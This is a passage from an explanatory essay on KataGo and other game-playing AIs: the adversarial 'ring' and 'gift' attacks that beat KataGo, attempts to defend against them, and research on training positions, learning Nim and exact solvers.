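The researchers then trained a new adversary against KataGo with the passing fix, and it found a weakness that doesn't depend on the scoring rules. The adversary builds a small living group inside KataGo's area, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of connected stones. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, and KataGo loses too many points to recover.

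KataGo has plenty of time to save the ring but does not detect the danger. It usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until a move or two before the capture. According to the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, by then it is far too late to save the stones.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the passing fix | 1,048 | 100% |
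| 4,096 visits, with the passing fix | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits, without the fix | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search made the adversary win less often, but KataGo remained vulnerable at every amount they tried. The adversary used only 600 visits, and giving it more didn't help, so it wasn't winning by looking further ahead. Its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

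Unlike Lan and colleagues' altered boards, these games started from the empty board, so they test the champion's guarantee. Nobody has solved 19 × 19 Go, but a program that loses with both colours cannot be a champion, as was the case for AlphaZero. With ten million visits, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games. If each program played Black in half of them, the adversary won at least 11 games with each colour, so KataGo lost at least 11 games that it could have held. By the strict definition, then, it was not a champion even with this much search.

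### Beating KataGo without being good at Go

The adversary is a poor Go player. Human amateurs beat it, and Wang and colleagues report that even novices could beat it on a public Go server. Yet it scored 97.3% against KataGo, a program that beats professionals, and by the Elo formula that score would place it about 620 points above KataGo. No single rating can predict all these results. Beating KataGo shows that KataGo has a weakness, but not that the winner is the better player in general.

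Wang and colleagues took their program's losses to amateurs as a sign that they had found a specific weakness in KataGo. A program that beat KataGo because it had been trained in the ordinary way to be stronger would beat amateurs too.

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low partly because its search predicted KataGo's replies, and the other two programs often played different ones.

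A person could transfer the method much better. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to build and capture rings without a computer's help. Pelrine then won more than 90% of games on the KGS server against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone outside the research team, and also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. The forum post rates Pelrine as a sixth-dan amateur and compares this level to an international master in chess. Other players later used rings against several more programs. The attack project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as well as Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

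Pelrine even won after letting the bot start with nine extra stones on the board. A human professional with that head start would win practically every game against any opponent, so the bot must have started from a winning position. Its loss therefore shows, without the argument about colours, that it was not a champion at nine-stone Go.

The forum post concludes from such results that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, but that depends on what "superhuman" means. KataGo still scores far better than people against opponents who play ordinary Go, which is what match strength measures. But the human wins refute the stronger claim that no person can beat KataGo.

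### Why a ring is hard to judge

To know whether a large group will survive, a player must consider the whole group, including its eyes and the number of empty points around it. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, so information from one end of a long chain has to pass through many layers to reach the other.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) reports a suggestion by KataGo's developer that such a network learns a local rule for whether a group is alive, and that the rule fails on larger groups. For example, a network might count the empty points beside a chain by passing a running total from stone to stone. The count stops at the ends of an ordinary chain, but on a ring it can return to the first stone and include the same points again, so the ring seems to have more empty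 points beside it than it does.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the problem inside the network by comparing its activity on boards with a ring and on nearly identical boards where changing one stone had broken the ring. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels. This helps locate where the network treats rings differently, but it doesn't reveal what rule the network uses.

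Convolution does not seem to be the whole explanation, because a Go program without it had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, in which every point on the board can exchange information with every other point in a single layer. The program reached roughly the level of top human players with 32,768 visits per move, but it still misjudged rings, even on an 11 × 11 board. With 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary. After the researchers trained the adversary further against it, the adversary won 78% of games, even though the program used 65,536 visits.

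In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues had more success with a network that alternates convolution and transformer layers. They began games from 24 positions where the adversary had already set up a ring. The adversary beat a purely convolutional network in 70.4% of these games and the mixed network in 23.9%. Both networks had learned from the same million human games, so the design seems to have made a difference.

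However, Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network. The vision transformer also lost few games to the old adversary until a new version of the adversary had adapted to it. The mixed network's ability to evaluate rings was limited too. When the researchers had it predict who would own the ring's stones, from −1 for White to +1 for Black, its average squared error was 1.07. The convolutional network's error was 2.58, but always answering zero would give an error of 1.

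This leaves the training games as a likely cause. In self-play, KataGo faces only opponents that play the way it does, so neither side is likely to build or attack a ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this lack of variety lets an agent learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails badly on rings. That fits the pattern in Connect Four, where errors were largest in positions that were rare in training.

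Rings are rare, which is also the best defence of KataGo. People had used the program since 2019 as an opponent and to analyse their games, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did. It matters little to someone who wants advice about an ordinary game. But rings are rare only because opponents have no reason to aim for them, and they could appear in game after game once Pelrine knew about the flaw.

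### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way.

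Tseng and colleagues attacked later KataGo networks, which had received more than twice as much of this training. They also tried two defences of their own, the vision transformer and repeated rounds of attack and defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo.

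The table shows how the new attacks did.

| Program attacked | Attack | Program's visits per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
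| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The extra training did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack won 27% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The original adversary won 72% against the network without the extra training, even when that network used ten million visits. The 4% in the table also suggests progress, since the original adversary won 97% of games against undefended KataGo with the same search.

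KataGo's May 2024 network had trained on still more ring positions, including some from the latest attacks, but a new adversary with a larger, more oblong ring beat it in more than half of their games. The rings look much alike to people and are about equally easy for them to defend against, but learning to handle one kind did not reliably help KataGo handle the next. A human expert could also reproduce attacks on the defended programs by hand.

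The repeated rounds of training had the same weakness. After each round, KataGo at 256 visits won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had just trained against, but rarely all of them, even though that adversary's strategy was poor and predictable. The separate adversary then learned to win 81% of its games against the final version at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the computing used to train that version.

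In this process, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, and that ways to find attacks with less computing would help. Their experiments don't rule this out, but they do show that a program's wins against every known adversary are poor evidence that it will beat the next one.

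In the "gift" attack in the table, which does not involve rings, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently so that it can capture one back. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier whole-board position, and the adversary arranges the game so that this rule blocks the recapture. A group that KataGo had effectively captured then survives.

The mistake is odd because KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids. The exchange wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more, but its success suggests that KataGo has serious weaknesses besides its handling of rings.

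### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed a lot since these tests. According to KataGo's training website, its first official release to support transformer networks came out in July 2026, and self-play began switching to them in late August. By September, a transformer was the project's strongest confidently rated network. The developers described transformers as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier models, and expected further gains from fixing training problems.

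The ratings come from more than two million games between KataGo networks, so they measure how well a network wins matches against similar networks. Tseng and colleagues' results give no reason to expect that a transformer alone will solve the problem with rings. But the results do not show that the new networks are as vulnerable as the old ones, because the researchers attacked nothing newer than the network of May 2024, and their own transformer was much weaker than KataGo's. Training a new adversary against the current networks would test this, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

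KataGo lost a match in July 2026 to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin won 2–1, taking the deciding game by 11.5 points, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours per game. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that the organisers stopped KataGo from calculating during Shin's turns.

Shin began every game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and won by avoiding fights and protecting that lead. As in Leela's odds games, the program very probably started from a lost position. The match shows KataGo's strength under those conditions, and Shin needed that handicap to win by ordinary play. Pelrine, an amateur, had beaten an earlier version of KataGo while giving it a nine-stone handicap.

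## Can training or search make a champion into an expert?

Training on rings protected KataGo against the kinds of ring it had practised on, but not against a new kind. Longer searches reduce errors but do not eliminate them. Leela, for example, still made 89 mistakes in the four-piece endings. Researchers have therefore tried starting training games from more positions, giving the network more information, and leaving some decisions to programs that calculate exact answers.

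### Starting self-play in the middle of a game

Trudeau and Bowling built Go-Exploit, a version of AlphaZero that starts some self-play games from the normal starting position and others from a position picked at random from an archive it keeps. In every game, the agent chooses its first few moves with some randomness. AlphaZero does this only near the opening, but a Go-Exploit game can begin at any stage, so the agent also tries unusual moves late in the game.

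Some versions of the archive store the positions from earlier games. Others store the positions that the search examined, including those that follow moves the agent rejected. This second kind contains positions further from good play, where a champion is most likely to lack practice.

Starting games from later positions also makes them shorter. In Connect Four, plain AlphaZero finished about 147 games between network updates, while Go-Exploit finished more than 323. Each game has one result, so the value network had more than twice as many independent results to learn from.

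Trudeau and Bowling trained 30 networks with each method and had them play each other. The table gives Go-Exploit's win rate against plain AlphaZero.

| Positions in the archive | Connect Four, end of training | 9 × 9 Go, a third of the way | 9 × 9 Go, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions played | 64.3% | 79.0% | 64.1% |
| Recent positions played | 59.3% | 79.5% | 65.5% |
| A sample of positions searched | 60.3% | 79.0% | 67.0% |
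| Recent positions searched | 63.2% | 75.3% | 65.2% |

The leads at the end of training convert to about 65 to 125 Elo points. Much of the benefit was faster learning. In Go, both methods ended with similar scores against a fixed opponent, a tree-search program called MCTS-Solver. In Connect Four, plain AlphaZero could match Go-Exploit's final score against that opponent with different settings, but it took longer.

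Go-Exploit's value network also predicted game results better. In Connect Four, its average squared error on positions from complete games was between 0.151 and 0.170, compared with 0.196 for plain AlphaZero. But each agent was predicting the results of its own games. An agent that always misses a forced win will correctly predict that it won't win, so this error can fall while the network is still wrong about the position's true value.

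This evidence comes from matches and predictions, not from comparing Go-Exploit's moves with a solver's, so it doesn't show how much closer Go-Exploit came to expert play. Kong and colleagues used a solver but did not test Go-Exploit. They suggest that testing it with one would help separate the effect of the training positions from the effect of better answers.

The archive is limited to positions that the agent has played or searched, and a position stored many times is more likely to be picked. In tic-tac-toe, Grupen and colleagues started from random legal positions instead, which removed almost all the large value errors. But tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions. In Go, random starts could cover only a tiny share of the legal positions, and good play on those would not guarantee good play on the rest.

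### KataGo's starting positions

KataGo has varied its training games since 2019. On a 19 × 19 board, it began each game by drawing an average of about 14 moves from its policy network's probabilities, without searching. It gave Black extra stones in 5% of games. In another 5%, it picked three to ten random moves early in the game and played the one its network rated best. It also branched off from 2.5% of positions to try a different move, so that the network could learn to answer moves that a full search would reject.

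Trudeau and Bowling tested KataGo's random openings and branches in Connect Four. The agent trained with them learned slightly faster than plain AlphaZero, but the improvement was much smaller than Go-Exploit's.

These methods still depend on moves that KataGo's network suggests or that chance produces, so its developers also add positions from outside. In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* (2021), KataGo's creator David Wu, writing as lightvector, described the procedure and asked users to send in positions that KataGo misjudged. About once a month, Wu gave the training program game records containing such positions, and KataGo played games from them without being told the right move. If a move it had overlooked led to good results, training made the network more likely to suggest that move.

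This works only if KataGo also plays the following moves well enough to show that the overlooked move is good. lightvector warns that the real blind spot may lie several moves deeper, in which case someone must find the deeper move and add the position where it matters.

In 2020, KataGo's developers tried taking 5% to 10% of starting positions from human games and other outside sources. For some of these positions, they also supplied a "hint", an unexpected move that the search had to examine more deeply. According to KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, the resulting networks might be slightly weaker in games against other KataGo networks, perhaps because they had to learn many shapes that rarely arise in such games.

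The ratings from that period are consistent with this warning. According to KataGo's published history, its highest-rated network gained 74 Elo points in the three weeks before the experiments with outside data, but only 3 in the following four weeks. There was no parallel run without the outside data, so progress may have slowed for another reason. The ratings also don't show whether the networks had learned the new positions, because their opponents were mostly other KataGo networks, which seldom played into those positions.

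Training on neglected positions can also damage play elsewhere. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a network trained for several months on 9 × 9 boards alone, including many positions that the main networks had misjudged. It became one of the strongest KataGo networks on that board but lost its ability to evaluate other board sizes accurately. A small network by the contributor lionffen, by contrast, seems to have been optimised for matches against very strong programs, and may play badly when it is losing or in unfamiliar situations.

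By November 2026, KataGo's public training run had produced about 106 million games and 5.4 billion training positions, a tiny fraction of Go's possible positions. Adding known mistakes to the training games can fix them and perhaps similar ones, but it cannot show that no others remain.

### Training on one very hard problem

Wu also tested how much KataGo could learn by concentrating on a single position, problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*. Inoue Dōsetsu Inseki, a leading Japanese player, compiled this collection of Go problems in 1713. Many players consider problem 120 the hardest ever composed. It involves fights between very large groups, and an early choice can matter a hundred moves later.

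Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, which describes the experiment, reports that all earlier Go programs, including KataGo, failed almost completely on this problem and missed many of the key moves. *Igo Hatsuyōron 120* (2019), a website about the problem, gives several likely reasons. Neural networks have trouble judging races to capture large groups, and the programs had probably never encountered such an unusual position. The programs also can't update what their networks have learned while searching for a move.

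In 2019, Wu took KataGo's strongest network and trained it for another week on 28 graphics processors. About 70% of the self-play games began from positions in the problem. One in six of these started from the original position, and the rest started from later positions taken from human solutions and lines that KataGo preferred. The other 30% were ordinary games, included to keep KataGo good at normal Go.

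Wu did not give KataGo the moves people thought were best. The aim of the problem is to get the best possible score, so Wu adjusted the extra points for White until KataGo rated each starting position as about even. A one-point mistake could then decide the game.

KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising moves that people had found. One of the strangest, which Go players call the "guzumi" move, appeared only in the last few days of training. KataGo also found three new moves in the main line. In the best human solution, Black won by three points, but with the new moves KataGo estimated that White would win by one or two.

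KataGo still made errors after this training. In some lines, its estimates were far from the results when the lines were played out, and it sometimes needed tens of thousands of simulations to settle on what seemed to be the right move. Human players had begun to check the new moves and found support for them, but nobody had an exact solution to compare them with.

*KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, by Friday9i, describes a later, longer attempt, in which another KataGo network was trained for 11 months, mostly on two consumer graphics processors. Thomas Redecker, an amateur who had studied the problem for years, looked for mistakes in each new version and supplied positions around them. KataGo then trained on these positions until it handled them well.

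The result was a line of 205 moves that ends with White ahead by one point. The website *Igo Hatsuyôron 120* reports that KataGo found this line in less than four months and kept it through seven more months of training, despite several attempts to make it explore alternatives. That is good evidence that the line is hard to improve, but the researchers acknowledge that they may have overlooked a crucial move. If KataGo keeps missing such a move, more training games will not reveal it.

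These runs show that an AlphaZero-style agent can learn to play a position it once completely misjudged. But Wu needed a week of training and years of earlier human analysis to improve play around one problem, and left open whether a more efficient method exists. The improvement also does not necessarily extend to other problems, as Zahavy and colleagues found when they tested their chess agent on unfamiliar fortresses.

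### Giving the network the previous position

More varied games may not help if the network can't learn the rule the game requires. In *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks* (2024), a retitled version of the paper on learning bottlenecks, Riis tries to make Nim easier for the network by showing it the previous position as well as the current one.

Suppose a player leaves a position with nim-sum zero, and the opponent then reduces one heap from x to x′. The nim-sum of the new position is

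$$\delta=x\oplus x',$$

where ⊕ means adding in binary without carrying. The player can restore zero by making a move that changes a heap by the same δ. This requires looking at the heap that changed and finding a suitable heap for the reply, but not adding up the whole board.

In Bouton's example, the player leaves heaps of 9, 5 and 12. The opponent reduces the 9 to 7. In binary, 1001 ⊕ 0111 = 1110, so the reply must change a heap by 1110. Applying this change to the 12 gives 1100 ⊕ 1110 = 0010, so the player reduces the 12 to 2. Applying it to the 7 or the 5 would make the heap larger, which is illegal.

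Riis tested this idea on 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, using a million examples from play between a teacher that usually made perfect moves and an opponent that moved at random. Each network had to learn a winning reply to the opponent's last move. A network given only the current position chose correctly about 8% of the time, close to chance. A network also given the previous position levelled off at about 54% before becoming almost perfect. When each network guided a tree search with the same budget, the one given both positions also won far more of their games.

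The accuracy test checks individual positions, so it is more informative about expert play than a match. But the examples came with the correct answers, so the test doesn't show that an agent would discover the rule through self-play. It also leaves out many positions that an expert must handle.

The method works only if the previous nim-sum was zero. If it was a nonzero number s, the nim-sum after the opponent's move is s ⊕ δ, and a reply that changes a heap by δ brings it back to s, so the player repeats the earlier mistake of leaving a nonzero nim-sum.

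This happens on the board with a heap of 2 and 100 singles. Suppose the first player wrongly takes a single, leaving 99, and the opponent makes the same mistake, leaving 98. The opponent's move changed a heap by 1, so under the rule the first player takes another single, which loses. The correct move is to take the whole heap of 2, because the number of remaining singles, 98, is even.

A network that has learned only this rule can keep a winning position but can't regain one after its own mistake. It also can't find the opening move, because no earlier position exists. It could still be a champion on a fixed board by memorising a winning opening and then using the rule. To be an expert, it would also have to find the winning move in a mid-game position without a reliable history. It would then have to work out the nim-sum from the heaps alone, which the method was designed to avoid.

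A longer history could help if the network kept a running nim-sum from the start of the game. It would then have the current nim-sum even after both players had made mistakes. But it would need a complete record of the game and would have to update the nim-sum without error.

### How strong is the theoretical barrier?

Riis also gives a mathematical argument that networks can't learn Nim from the current position alone. The argument uses AC⁰, a class of circuits built from simple logic gates. These circuits have a fixed number of layers, and their size grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Mathematicians have proved that they can't compute parity for inputs of every length.

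Riis models a neural network with a fixed number of layers and with weights and thresholds drawn from a fixed set of values. AC⁰ circuits can compute anything these networks can, so no family of such networks can play every position correctly on ever larger Nim boards.

This result doesn't show that a network must fail on any particular board. Zhou and Riis cite hand-built networks which show that a large enough network can compute parity for 49 counters. Riis's model also doesn't let thresholds increase as the board grows, although ordinary computer numbers can represent thresholds much larger than any practical board needs. Riis replies that networks trained on noisy data can't learn the very sharp thresholds that parity requires. This claim about training may be true, but it isn't part of the proof.

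Riis argues that adding a tree search of polynomial length doesn't remove the barrier either, but only sketches the proof. A search can sometimes calculate parity by itself. For example, if the board has only single counters, a simulation that reaches the end of the game shows who wins, even if the network's predictions are useless. A complete proof would have to show that similar methods fail on harder boards.

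A system that can write and run programs can instead calculate the nim-sum exactly, for any number of heaps, in a few lines of code. General AI models can write such code, but Bouton published the rule in 1901, so reproducing it is not evidence that a model could discover it by playing. Chomp is a harder test because nobody knows a general rule for it. Any rule that a model proposes for Chomp still needs a proof, since it may fail, as the one that Padhi found with Claude did.

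### Letting an exact program decide

A chess program that looks up every position with seven or fewer pieces in a tablebase doesn't need to generalise in those positions, and it can avoid all of Leela's mistakes in the endings that Haque and colleagues tested. Its networks may still misjudge these positions, but the tablebase determines the moves. With more pieces on the board, the program still relies on its own search, and the tablebase helps only when that search reaches positions it contains.

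Training a network on a solver's exact answers is less reliable than looking them up, because the network copies the solver imperfectly. Kong and colleagues' Chomp agents still made mistakes after training with solver labels.

A mate solver can give exact answers in chess positions with too many pieces for a tablebase. It looks for a move that forces checkmate against every legal defence, and finding one proves that the attacker can win. If it checks every line up to ten moves and finds no forced mate, it has proved that none exists within that limit. If it runs out of time before finishing, it remains unknown whether there is one.

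The search in an AlphaZero-style agent does not guarantee that its chosen move is sound, because it may hardly examine a reply that refutes the move. An estimated 99% chance of winning is based only on the positions the search has examined.

More simulations make an oversight less likely, but no fixed number of them rules one out. A finished proof rules out oversights because it covers every reply by the losing side.

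KataGo's opening books for 7 × 7 Go show the difference. Its developers used KataGo's searches to build these collections of positions and recommended moves. The main choices in the first five to seven moves hardly changed even as the books grew to 50 times their earlier size. The developers suspect that most of the preferred lines are optimal, but they say the books don't solve the game, because the results are unproven and some evaluations are probably wrong.

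Neural networks can still help find proofs by ranking the moves for a solver to try first, while the solver checks all the replies that the proof requires. A bad ranking wastes time but can't make a completed proof wrong. Takizawa used Edax's estimates in a similar way to choose which Othello positions to solve.

Zhou and Riis point to work by Ti-Rong Wu and colleagues in 2022 and 2023 that adapted AlphaZero for this purpose. In 2022, the researchers trained a network to estimate how much effort a proof would take, because the move that is easiest to prove may not be the one a player would normally choose. In 2023, they kept training the network while the solver was running, so it could adapt to the positions the solver was working on.

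These methods can prove that a player is a champion if the solver finishes the proof from the starting position. Proving that a player is an expert would require exact answers or a proved rule for every reachable position, and nobody has come close to either in games as large as chess and Go.

An agent could instead run a solver before each move and use its answer whenever it finishes in time. Those moves would be correct however the position arose, even after several foolish moves by both players. In the remaining positions, the agent would have to rely on its networks and ordinary search, which don't guarantee a correct move. The solver would probably finish more often near the end of a game, where fewer continuations remain. Researchers can already check some Go endgames exactly. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) compares KataGo's endgame play with an exact solver's and examines whether deeper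 searches sometimes lead it to choose worse moves.
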